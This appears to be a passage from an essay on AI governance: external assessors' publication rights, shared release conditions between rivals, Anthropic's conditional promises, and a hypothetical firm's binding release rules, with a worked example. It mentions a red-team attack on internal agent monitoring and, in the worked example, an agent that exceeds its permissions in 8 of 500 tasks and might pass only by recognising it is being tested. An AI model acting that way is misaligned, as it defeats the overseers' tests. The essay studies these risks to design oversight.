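The rules on what assessors may publish are better than that criticism might suggest. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affected its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

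Assessors without a veto can still find problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed some serious ones quickly, but they also note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

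American meat inspection is a stronger arrangement. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The inspector therefore doesn't have to persuade the plant's managers to stop. For AI, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and escalation to a government body when a company's own governance has failed to deal with a serious concern. They don't propose an equivalent of the meat inspection rule.

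Even under the present arrangement, OpenAI could have assessors hold a dated copy of each internal release standard, count the attempts to meet it, and confirm whether it changed. Outsiders would then know whether GPT-6.2 Astra had met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. The assessors would need permission to publish those facts before a release, which Transluce's current terms don't give them.

### Conditions shared between rivals

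A condition that several companies share could reduce the gain from breaking it. Suppose Larkfield would lose $60 million by waiting while its rival released a model, but only $15 million if the rival waited too. An expected penalty of $20 million would be enough to make Larkfield wait if it trusted the rival to do the same.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

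The proposal is closer to a shared set of capability thresholds than a release condition. It would establish when companies need stronger safeguards, but the companies would still have to agree on how well those safeguards must work. The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, companies could stay within a perplexity limit while their models became more dangerous.

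Companies can also renegotiate a shared condition. If two of them have finished models that miss a floor, both gain by lowering it. The agreement needs a party that doesn't profit from the releases, such as a regulator or an independent body with its own veto. Public authorities would probably have to be involved anyway, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

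Anthropic's policy includes conditional promises that don't require an agreement. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead. It also makes a promise that applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and will delay development and release until it can. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

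Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, but Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises reward careful rivals, so they improve on a clause that only permits a company to lower its standards. But a single careless company among the relevant competitors is enough to suspend the duty to match careful rivals, and if that company is close behind, the promise about a clear lead doesn't apply either. Anthropic also acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

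If every company made the same conditional promise, each one's caution would depend on the others', so it would be stable for all of them to be careful or for none to be. Reliable evidence about each company would make it easier to reach the outcome where all are careful, and embedded assessors could supply some of that evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could eventually check whether companies are keeping commitments to slow development.

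### A condition for Larkfield

Larkfield can combine most of these clauses in one document. Suppose its board had adopted the following text in January, after appointing an outside panel of three people with fixed terms and no financial interest in the company:

1. **Requirements.** Larkfield will release a model only if it meets all four requirements. A missing result counts as a failure.
2. **Meaning of release.** Release means letting anyone outside Larkfield use the model, except assessors, or giving anyone its weights, including through a sale of the business. Until the model passes, staff may use it only to test and repair it in a closed environment.
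3. **Tests.** Before training starts, Larkfield deposits the tests, grading instructions and statistical method with an assessor chosen by the panel, and publishes their fingerprint. Test tasks include sessions as long as any that customers may run.
4. **Attempts.** The assessor runs the official tests and publishes the number of attempts. The first attempt uses 95% confidence bounds. If the model fails, Larkfield may submit one repaired version, which must pass every test again with new tasks and 99% bounds. After a second failure, Larkfield may not release any model built on the same base.
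5. **Faulty tasks.** The assessor may remove a faulty task only after someone who doesn't know the results has reviewed every task. The assessor publishes the score with and without the removed tasks.
6. **Changes.** A stricter rule applies as soon as Larkfield publishes it. A weaker rule, including a weaker version of this paragraph, applies only to base models whose training starts at least 90 days later.
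7. **Rivals.** A rival's release does not change any requirement for a model already in training.
8. **Exceptions.** Nobody at Larkfield may grant a waiver. The panel may unanimously allow named users to use a model for up to 30 days to stop severe harm that is already happening. It publishes its reasons first.
9. **Enforcement.** Larkfield needs the assessor's signed certificate for every release. It may not dismiss the assessor or a panel member except for misconduct that an independent arbitrator has confirmed, and a vacancy counts as a refusal. If Larkfield releases a model without a certificate or an exception under paragraph 8, a trustee pays its $200 million bond to a public fund.

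In June the assessor reports that the model exceeded its permissions in 8 of 500 tasks. The upper bound on its failure rate is 2.9%, above the 1% limit, so Larkfield gets no certificate.

The chief executive first asks the board to raise the limit to 3%, citing the records from older agents. The board may raise it, but the new limit can't apply to this model. Engineers then complain that some tasks were faulty. A reviewer who hasn't seen the results checks all 500 tasks and finds 15 faulty ones, including 3 of the 8 that the model failed. Removing them leaves 5 failures in 485 tasks and an upper bound of about 2.2%, so the model still fails.

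A sale to twenty trusted customers or a sale of the weights to another company would count as a release. When a rival launches a similar agent in July, the limit stays the same under paragraph 7, and Larkfield loses some business. Larkfield could release the model anyway and forfeit $200 million, but waiting three months would cost only $60 million.

The remaining choice is to repair the model. Larkfield trains it to respect permissions, and the assessor sets 1,500 new tasks. To pass at 99% confidence, the model may fail at most six of them. If the repair has cut the model's true failure rate to 0.2%, the model has about a 97% chance of passing. If the rate is still 1%, the chance is below 1%. The model must also retake the other tests.

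The condition could still fail in less visible ways. Larkfield's engineers could train the model on tasks that resemble the official tests, or the model could behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. After several years of working with Larkfield, the panel could come to share the company's view of what is reasonable. Larkfield could also argue in court that the bond is an unenforceable penalty, so lawyers should draft the bond paragraph before the board relies on it.

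The board can still choose a weaker standard for later models. If it publishes the 3% limit on 1 July, that limit can apply to a base model whose training starts on 29 September. Until then, anyone who thinks the old records are a poor guide to a more capable agent can argue against the change while no finished model's release depends on the decision.
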